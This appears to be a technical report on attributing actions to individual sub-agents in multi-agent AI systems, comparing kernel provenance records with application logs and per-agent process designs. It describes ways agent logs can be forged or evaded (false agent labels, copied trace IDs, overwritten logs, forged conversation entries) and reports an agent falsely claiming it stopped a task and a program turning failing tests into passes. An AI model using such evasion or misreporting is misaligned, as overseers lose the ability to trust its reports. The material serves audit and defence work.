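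A log that contains only the request ID, model, duration and token count is not enough to identify which sub-agent performed an action. Suppose a provider runs two sub-agents for one request, and one of them fetches a page with hidden instructions. The log entry would be the same whichever sub-agent fetched the page, so by the survival test, the identity of that sub-agent is lost.

Anthropic's products export more in some respects. For each model request, Claude Code's trace can include the provider's request ID and the ID of the subagent that made it. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes similar data for Cowork, its agent for general office work: the model, token counts, estimated cost, duration and errors of each request. A `prompt.id` connects everything that followed from one user prompt, so, like a trace ID, it could cover several agents.

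This information is mostly about the requests a customer's agent made, rather than what happened on the provider's servers. The `traceresponse` header gives Claude Code a reference to a server-side trace, but an investigator needs access to that trace to use the reference. With OpenAI's hosted sub-agents, the developer's application can log the agent name and `call_id` that arrive with each tool call and pass both to the function that opens the file, but it cannot read the encrypted messages between those agents.

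## Can an annotation made by the agent's own program be believed?

Markers, spans and `TRACEPARENT` values all come from the program under investigation, which makes them less trustworthy. The kernel record can contradict some of these annotations. But when several agents share a process, investigators can't use it to check the agent's name, which is the part they need most.

### Missing, mistaken and false annotations

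In the constructed run, the host program emits a marker for agent B at 1.895 seconds, just before process 4100 starts the shell. The marker could fail in three ways:

- It could be missing. The latest marker on the thread would then be C's, from 1.489 seconds.
- It could be mistaken, because `current_agent` still holds C's ID after the switch to B.
- It could be false, because some code in the process deliberately emits C's ID.

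In each case, an analyst would attribute the shell, and therefore `out.patch`, to C, but the remedies differ. Numbering the markers reveals when the recorder dropped one, but not when the program never emitted one. A developer can find mistaken labels by running agents whose actions are known in advance. To expose a false label, an investigator needs evidence that the program could not have written.

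Missing entries occur in ordinary use. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding agent SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per model response. If the model requests several, SWE-agent refuses the response and saves neither the response nor the refusal. Refusals of this or one other kind occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The refused calls never ran, so they left no unexplained kernel events, but the log does not show what the model requested. Of 365 unaltered records from five agent programs, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those were SWE-agent's.

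### Why a shared process is the hard case

The kernel protects each process's memory from other processes, but it doesn't separate agents within a process. Any code running in process 4100 can generally call `current_agent.set("C")` or emit a marker for C. Giving each agent a secret signing key wouldn't help, because all the keys would be in the same memory. If each agent had its own process, the kernel could at least record which process a label came from.

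A model only produces text, so the risk depends on what the host program does with that text. If B's only tool is a shell, its commands run in a child process with separate memory. But if B can run Python code inside the host program, that code can use any agent's label. *Agent libOS* reduces this risk by running agent-written tools in a separate JavaScript runtime, which can reach the agent system only through a fixed set of calls.

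A shell can still interfere through files. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple JSON log, which malicious tools or extensions can overwrite. If shell 4107 edited the host program's log, the kernel record would contain a write to that file by 4107, which should make an investigator suspicious. A write by code in 4100 would look like ordinary logging.

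Saved conversations have the same problem. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents, and all three accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation when they resumed it. So when B continues in process 5310, its history may contain a message that nobody sent. In one of the three, a sub-agent could also label its report with a false sender, and the label looked the same as a real one. A log of hand-offs should therefore take the sender from the host program's data, not from the message text.

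Propagated identifiers are also easy to copy. Li and colleagues found that a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. A shell working for B could copy the `TRACEPARENT` of a shell working for C and send it to a remote service, whose log would then point to C.

Some programs seal their logs with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added one to the coding agent aider and made aider write 28 false records, half with a model response left out and half with an invented sentence. All 28 passed the chain's verification because they were already false when aider sealed them. The team also audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* similarly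 notes that a trace proven to be unaltered can still contain a wrong inferred link.

### What kernel evidence can refute

By the survival test, kernel evidence refutes a claim if the claim is false in every history that could have left the record. The table applies this to the constructed run. The second, third and fourth claims are invented errors in the application's log:

| Claim in the application's log | Kernel record | Conclusion |
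|---|---|---|
| B's tool call started a shell at 1.900 | 4100 starts 4107 at 1.900 | A shell did start, but B's role is unconfirmed |
| C started another shell at 3.000 | 4100 has no other child | Refuted, if the recorder lost nothing |
| C wrote `results.txt` at 2.400 | No process opens that file | Refuted, if the recorder lost nothing |
| B was running in 4100 at 75.000 | 4100 exits at 60.000 | Refuted |
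| B, not C, opened `notes.txt` | 4100 opens it while hosting both | Undecided |

The claim about 75 seconds conflicts with a recorded exit, so the investigator can reject it even if the log is incomplete. The claims about the second shell and `results.txt` only lack matching records. Suppose a recorder loses 1% of process starts at random, and an application accurately reports 200 shell commands. On average, two of those commands would have no matching process start, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. One unmatched command is therefore weak evidence of a false report.

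Real agents make claims that process evidence refutes. In tests by Li and colleagues, one coding agent reported that it had stopped a task, but the task's process kept running. Dai and colleagues altered an agent program so that it changed failing test results into passing ones before the model or the log received them. A separate record of process exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter, and raised no alarm in 14 runs where the program reported results unchanged. This check wouldn't work for C's tests, which ran in the remote sandbox, unless the sandbox's operator supplied the exit code.

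Kernel records cannot settle the last row of the table, because a log that consistently swaps B and C still matches every kernel event.

An independent record of model traffic can narrow the choice. Dai and colleagues kept such a record outside the agent program, along with a log of processes and file changes, and compared this evidence with the program's own record in both directions. Using rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In the constructed run, a similar record could show that the shell command came from a response in the conversation that began with the instruction to write a patch. A marker naming C would conflict with that record. But this comparison has the same limits as AgentSight's matching of responses to events. The benchmark also tested only whether records were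 accurate, not whether investigators could distinguish agents within one process.

Reading a record carefully is a much less reliable way to detect changes than checking it against a second record. When the team asked three language models to find the altered records, the model that best distinguished them flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

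### Errors in the kernel's own record

A disagreement between the two records doesn't prove that the application is wrong. In the DARPA data with the disconnected pipes, Kimm and colleagues also found 158,850 files and 11,600 processes that appeared in events without the records needed to identify them. If one of those unidentified files could be `results.txt`, an investigator can't rule out that C wrote it, as its annotation states.

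Records can also list events in the wrong order. The data often listed a process's exit before other events from the same process, so an investigator who read the entries in that order might reject a true claim that an agent was still running. Processor cores have separate clocks, which can differ by hundreds of nanoseconds, and some recorders store times only to the millisecond. An investigator can safely reject the claim that B was running 15 seconds after process 4100 exited, but not a claim about the last millisecond before the exit. If a marker and the file access after it have the same recorded time, the investigator needs a sequence number to know which came first.

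Other errors record links that never existed. Programs often discard output by writing it to `/dev/null`, and others read from `/dev/null` to get empty input. No data passes from the writers to the readers, but a simple graph connects every writer to every later reader. Kimm and colleagues counted about 4 billion possible paths through `/dev/null` and terminal devices. If a shell working for C wrote to `/dev/null` and one working for B then read from it, the graph could appear to confirm a false claim that C had passed data to B.

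Their system, *Improv*, repairs much of this. It numbers every system call from a shared counter and treats the input and output sides of a terminal as separate objects. In three benchmarks, the collector eAudit left 2.21 million of 62.7 million events (about 3.5%) out of order, and *Improv* corrected all of those. The repairs raised the collector's processor use from 3.1% to 5.5% of the benchmark's. *Improv* gets the missing details from the kernel, so it depends on the kernel not having been compromised by an attacker.

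A hostile program can make the recorder write the wrong file name, so an accurate log can conflict with the kernel record even if the kernel is sound. Houssel and colleagues found that 96 of the system calls vulnerable to this kind of attack take a file name or file handle. They concluded that most of the recorders used in the 13 tools they studied can't guarantee that events are both accurate and complete.

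### Grading links and marking gaps

Since both records can be wrong, a graph that joins them should preserve where each link came from. *ExecWeave* separates links that the agent's software reported, links that a collector observed, and links that *ExecWeave* inferred by matching. Wong and Chen grade the evidence for each link as follows:

| Grade | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|
| A | A recorded system call, marked as causal |
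| B | A periodic snapshot of processes, marked as causal |
| C | An observation tied only to the session, or a link explicitly marked as non-causal |
| D | An inference or a matching rule |
| U | Missing or insufficient evidence |

An inferred link gets a D even if it is marked as non-causal. A finding that depends on several links gets the lowest of their grades. In the constructed run, the link between process 4107 and `out.patch` could get an A based on a system-call trace. If *ExecWeave* had connected B's tool call to 4107 by matching the command, that link would get a D, and so would the finding that B wrote the patch.

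The grades describe the type of evidence, not whether its source is honest. *ExecWeave* can mark a link based on an exact shared request ID as neither inferred nor causal, and such a link gets a C under these rules. It would rank above a command match even if the program under investigation had supplied a false ID. A low grade also doesn't protect against the false matches that missing processes can cause, which is why Wong and Chen consider an explicit "unknown" safer than a guess.

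*Agent libOS* addresses missing evidence by having its developers specify which records must exist for each type of protected operation, such as the tool call, the permission decision and the result. A completeness check lists any that are missing. If a host program required a marker for each shell call, a similar check would report that B's marker was missing, so the analyst would not apply C's earlier marker by default. In the system's own safety tests, an action with an unknown outcome makes the test result invalid instead of counting as a success or a failure.

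A complete set of records can still be wrong. For example, a well-formed marker that names C instead of B would pass a completeness check. The *Agent libOS* paper states that completeness doesn't show that an action was safe or that an outside service behaved honestly, and an administrator with access to the database can alter the evidence.

### The case for each kind of evidence

Investigators who distrust self-reports can place a recorder outside the application, as Zheng and colleagues did with AgentSight. *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (Bates, Tian and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that accepts provenance from applications, because they have information the operating system can't observe, but treats it as less trustworthy than the kernel's own. Before storing this provenance, the system checks the application with a Linux facility that measures program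 files. The check can show that the expected program is running, but that program can still emit a mistaken label.

The argument for instrumentation is that a program can record information that outside observers can't see. *Issues in Automatic Provenance Collection* (Braun, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes "observed" provenance, which a system collects by watching, from "disclosed" provenance, which a user or application supplies. Observation requires no cooperation, but it can produce false links because the system records events without their meaning. The paper's example is a biology program that can record exactly which analysis it ran but may not have access to the version of the maths library it used. The operating system can record the version but not the analysis. A scientist needs both records to find out why the same analysis gave different results a week later.

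When agents share one process, the application has to supply the agent's name, as advocates of instrumentation rightly argue. But the name can be trusted only if all the code that can write it can be trusted. *Right to History* (2026) suggests a sensible division of work, in which the agent's software declares its actions and system-call records are used to check those declarations. This check catches invented processes and files, but the application still decides whether an action is attributed to B or C.

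### How to write an attribution

An attribution should let the reader distinguish what the kernel recorded from what the application reported. It should:

1. State the effect and the process that caused it, with any doubt about the kernel record.
2. Name the agent and the source of that name.
3. State whether any evidence for the name came from outside the program that supplied it.
4. List the agents that remain possible if the name is wrong.

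For the patch in the constructed run, this gives:

The kernel record shows that process 4100 started process 4107 at 1.900 seconds and that 4107 wrote `out.patch` at 2.300 seconds. The host program's marker names B as the agent running when the shell started. The application trace also contains a matching shell call by B, but the host program wrote both the marker and the trace. If they are wrong, A or C could have started the shell.

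If the marker and the trace entry were both missing, the attribution would have to name "A, B or C".

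## Would giving each agent its own process solve the problem?

If each agent had its own process, ordinary process numbers would distinguish the agents, and the host program wouldn't need to emit a marker each time it switched between them. This would settle most questions about what an agent did on the local machine. It would use more memory, and it wouldn't help with shared servers, remote services or agents that move to a new process.

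### Quine: an agent as an operating-system process

Ke designed Quine to run each agent as a process under POSIX, the standard that defines how programs use Unix-like operating systems. Each feature of an agent has a counterpart:

| Agent | Process |
|---|---|
| Identity | PID |
| Task | Program arguments, set at the start |
| Material to work on | Standard input |
| Result and diagnostics | Standard output and standard error |
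| Success or failure | Exit status |
| Current context | Process memory |
| Notes for a child or for its own next stage | Environment variables |
| Long-term memory | Files |
| Delegating | `fork`: start a child agent with a new task |
| Continuing with an empty context | `exec`: restart the program under the same PID |
| Finishing | `exit` |

The program has about 5,700 lines of code and compiles to a single 9.8 MB file that both parents and children run. The model runs remotely and can request four tools: `sh`, which runs a shell command, and the last three operations in the table.

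This mapping makes delegation visible to a kernel recorder. The child's task is one of its program arguments, and the kernel receives those through `execve`. A recorder that saves them therefore has the text of the instruction as well as the parent's PID. Agents can also work in a shell pipeline:

```bash
git diff | ./quine "List the changes" | ./quine "Rate the risk of each"
```

Both agents are processes and the hand-off between them is a pipe, so a provenance graph can include all three without the agents' help. But Quine may trigger a known recording error, because it gives each shell command copies of the agent's own input and output under new descriptor numbers. Duplicated descriptors are one reason the DARPA data examined by Kimm and colleagues contained disconnected pipes.

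Ke's paper is inconsistent about what a child agent inherits. In one passage, the child inherits its parent's context history, but in others it starts with its own context. A child that inherits the history could act on anything its parent had read. Process-level tracking covers both cases because it links a child to everything its parent read before starting it.

Ke tested whether the design works, but not its speed or its value for provenance. In one run, an agent had eight turns to search 1,000 files for unusual content. It started 10 children, and some of those started another 25 in total, making a tree of 36 sessions. The test in which an agent cleared its context nine times used eight samples of up to 279,000 tokens. Quine succeeded on all eight, while loading the whole text at once failed on most.

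Ke also describes what processes don't provide. The operating system can restrict which files an agent may open, but it doesn't select what is relevant to the agent's task. An agent can't undo its actions and still keep what it learned from them. Other programs can't refer to parts of its reasoning, and the process model covers only one machine. The last two limits also apply to provenance.

### Agent libOS: processes the kernel doesn't know about

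*Agent libOS* uses much of the same vocabulary for a different design. Its runtime keeps each "AgentProcess" as a record, and operations called spawn, fork, exec and wait change these records. The runtime is an ordinary Python program with a pool of worker threads that advance whichever AgentProcesses are ready. Starting a child AgentProcess therefore need not start a kernel process.

Other runtimes also borrow operating-system terms. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes one that is marketed as "The Linux of AI Agents" but runs as a Node.js library inside the host application's process. Investigators need to check how a runtime hosts its agents, because a "process" in its documentation may not correspond to a process in the kernel's record.

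*Agent libOS* records lineage that a kernel can't. It links model calls to tool calls and their effects. For each prompt, it also lists the candidate stored items and records which ones it included and which it shortened. If `config.env` were such an item, this list would show whether the runtime put it in B's prompt, which process records can't show. The runtime also gives new identifiers to agents copied from a checkpoint.

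These records cover only actions that pass through the runtime, and the paper doesn't claim to trace the whole machine. The worker threads could make it easier to join these records to the kernel's. An AgentProcess apparently keeps its worker thread while it waits for a model. If so, the runtime could publish the agent's identifier once for each turn on a thread, instead of at every pause.

### The constructed run with three processes

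Suppose that A stays in process 4100 and starts B as process 4101 and C as process 4102. The steps are the same as before, except that C now needs its own connection to the tool server:

```text
0.950  4100  starts 4101 and 4102
1.210  4101  reads notes.txt
1.216  4102  reads config.env
1.480  4101  connects to tool server 4200
1.482  4101  sends data to 4200
1.488  4102  connects to tool server 4200
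1.490  4102  sends data to 4200
1.900  4101  starts 4107, which runs /bin/sh
2.050  4102  connects to the sandbox
2.120  4102  sends encrypted data
2.300  4107  writes out.patch
```

The record still doesn't contain the names A, B and C, but it groups their events correctly. An investigator only has to match three names to three processes. There are 3! = 6 ways to do this, so about 2.6 bits of information are missing, compared with 12.7 bits when the agents shared a process. This amount no longer grows with the number of events. If the investigator knows that A started the other two, only 1 bit is missing, and one log entry naming the agent in process 4101 supplies it.

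The next table assumes that the investigator has this entry and that the recorder lost nothing:

| Question | Agents share a process | Each agent has a process |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the shell? | A, B or C | B |
| Who opened `config.env`? | A, B or C | C |
| Who contacted the sandbox? | A, B or C | C |
| Did A start B? | Unknown | A's process started B's |
| What did A tell B? | Unknown | Unknown, unless the recorder saved the text |
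| Whose request made the tool server read a file? | Unknown | Unknown if both had sent requests |
| What did the tests do in the sandbox? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Is the agent in process 5310 B again? | Unknown | Unknown |

The kernel's records show that agent A's process started agent B's, but not whether A's model requested it or the program always starts B at that point.

If each agent has its own process, each connection to the tool server belongs to one agent, so an investigator can tell which agent sent each request. But the server, process 4200, still serves both agents, so the records could still falsely link `config.env` to `out.patch` through it.

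If each agent has its own process, the recorder can capture that one agent sent a message to another, unless they communicate through shared memory. But process-level tracking assumes that a message may depend on everything its sender has read. In the earlier example of four agents that each make 10 reads and 5 writes, separate processes reduce the links between reads and writes from 800 to 200. All 800 links return if each agent finishes reading, sends a one-word message to each of the others, and waits for theirs before it writes. Separate processes may therefore do little to help an investigator trace data through a team that exchanges frequent status messages, although the record still shows which agent wrote each file.

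**Resumed agents.** When B resumes in process 5310, the kernel still records that process as unrelated to B's earlier one. Giving each agent its own user account would help. Recorders commonly save the user ID, and child processes normally inherit it, so B's events would have the same ID before and after the restart. The program that launches the agents would need permission to assign accounts, and investigators would have to trust it to assign them correctly.

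Giving each agent its own process would not separate the data within that agent's context. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found that all four agents it tested put trusted and untrusted data into a shared context. Running each of those agents in its own process would not show which of that data led to an action.

The design also works only if each process hosts no more than one agent over its lifetime. A developer might reuse a pool of running processes to save start-up time, and one process would again serve several agents in turn.

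### Memory, start-up time and sharing

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured Claude Code on 144 software tasks, each in its own container. The agent program used about 185 MB of memory before its tools did heavy work. At that rate, 20 agents would need about 3.7 GB and 64 would need about 12 GB. Tools raised a task's peak memory to as much as 4 GB, but separating the agents doesn't cause that increase, because agents in a shared process would start the same tools. A smaller agent program may need much less than 185 MB. Ke gives no memory figure for Quine.

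After a `fork`, the parent and child share memory pages until one of them changes a page, which reduces the overhead. But `fork` copies only the thread that calls it (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *TimeTravelContainer*), so a developer can't use it to split a running, multi-threaded host into separate agents. The host would have to start a new process each time it creates an agent.

In tests by Zheng and colleagues, starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of total task time. Most of that time went to the container software remapping file ownership in large images, which an ordinary process doesn't need. Sandboxes can also start faster from a saved snapshot. *Readie* (2026) reports that a sandbox restored this way was ready in 0.29–0.42 seconds.

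Hand-offs become slower because the sender has to copy a message out of its own memory. The delay is probably small compared with the time a model takes to respond. *AgenTEE* (2026) measured an agent's queries to a model on the same device. Placing the two in separate, hardware-protected virtual machines added less than 5.15% to the total time, compared with ordinary processes that shared memory. The test didn't cover messages between agents, and running agents as separate network services can add more overhead. *MAESTRO* (2026) found non-trivial communication overhead in kagent, a framework for distributed agents, and a failure when kagent's controller ran out of disk space.

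Separate processes also lose the shared connection pool and any data the host kept in memory for all its agents. Each process has to set up its own encrypted connections. A local proxy could let the agents share connections again, but all their requests would then leave through the proxy's process, and an investigator would again need a request ID to tell which agent sent each one.

### Containers and small virtual machines

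Containers and virtual machines often enclose a whole task instead of one agent. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes hosted platforms that run each task in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A parent agent and its sub-agents share the same agent program inside the microVM, so it separates one customer's task from another's but doesn't separate A, B and C. The microVM's kernel, not the host's, handles the system calls made inside it, so the recorder has to run inside the microVM.

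Wu and colleagues reduced memory use by 34–45% in tests with three coding agents, partly by moving an agent program's memory to disk while it waits. To do this, they added a helper process that sends model requests and starts tools on the agent's behalf. A recorder would therefore trace a tool to the helper rather than to the agent program.

A machine can also run fewer microVMs than containers. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports stable operation with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs per machine. One reason for the difference is that the host and each microVM can keep separate copies of the same file data in memory.

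Some methods of saving resources make it harder to match an agent to a container. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's conversation in an outside controller, removes its container while the agent is idle, and builds a new one when the agent needs to act. Runs on a set of software tasks averaged 397 removals, with about 2 seconds of overhead for each, compared with about 4 seconds on scientific tasks. One agent can therefore use many containers in succession, so the controller has to log which agent each container served.

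Guo and colleagues take the opposite approach and copy a running container, including its processes and files, so that an agent can try several options from the same point. For a chip-design program, their method reduced copying time from 86.5 to 1.03 seconds and memory use across the copies by 31–72%. The container's programs run on a kernel that is itself an ordinary program and keeps their process numbers and file tables in its own memory. A recorder on the host may therefore miss both the container's process tree and the moment of copying. Two copies can also have different versions of a file under the same name, so the record must include the copy's ID.

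### One thread per agent, or separate processes for tools

Giving each agent its own thread uses fewer resources than giving it a process. In the original run, thread IDs would separate all eight events in process 4100, as long as no work moved to a pool thread. But the agents would still share memory, so the kernel still could not detect hand-offs, and labels would be as easy to misuse as before.

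Another option is to keep the agents together but start a new process for every tool call with an outside effect. The host program would put the agent's ID in that process's environment. The six such calls that B and C made in process 4100 would then each have their own process. Calls that overlap in time would no longer mix, so the records would show whether B or C produced each of the three events that markers around tool calls left ambiguous. The agent IDs would still have to come from the host program. Without them, there are 3⁶ = 729 ways to assign the six processes to three agents, or about 9.5 bits of missing information.

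Many agents already run shell commands in separate processes, so the main change would be to do the same for file access and network requests. Each of these calls would then have to start a process. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, tools that read or edited files usually took less than half a second, so users might notice a slow start. Each network call would also have to open a new connection.

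| Need | Suitable design | What the application must still record |
|---|---|---|
| Debug a trusted team of agents cheaply | One thread per agent, or a shared process with markers | Which agent is on each thread, and all hand-offs |
| Find out which agent changed a file or contacted a server | A separate process for each tool call | The agent's ID at each start, and all hand-offs |
| Keep agents from reading each other's secrets or using each other's labels | One process and user account per agent | Each agent's process and run, and request IDs for shared servers |
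| Separate customers on one machine | One container or microVM per task, with one of the other designs inside | Which task and agents each container served |

Running tools in separate processes offers most of the benefit for the least change if a coding agent already runs most of its tools as shell commands. Giving each agent its own process is worth the extra memory when agents run code they wrote, because the kernel then prevents that code from directly changing another agent's memory.
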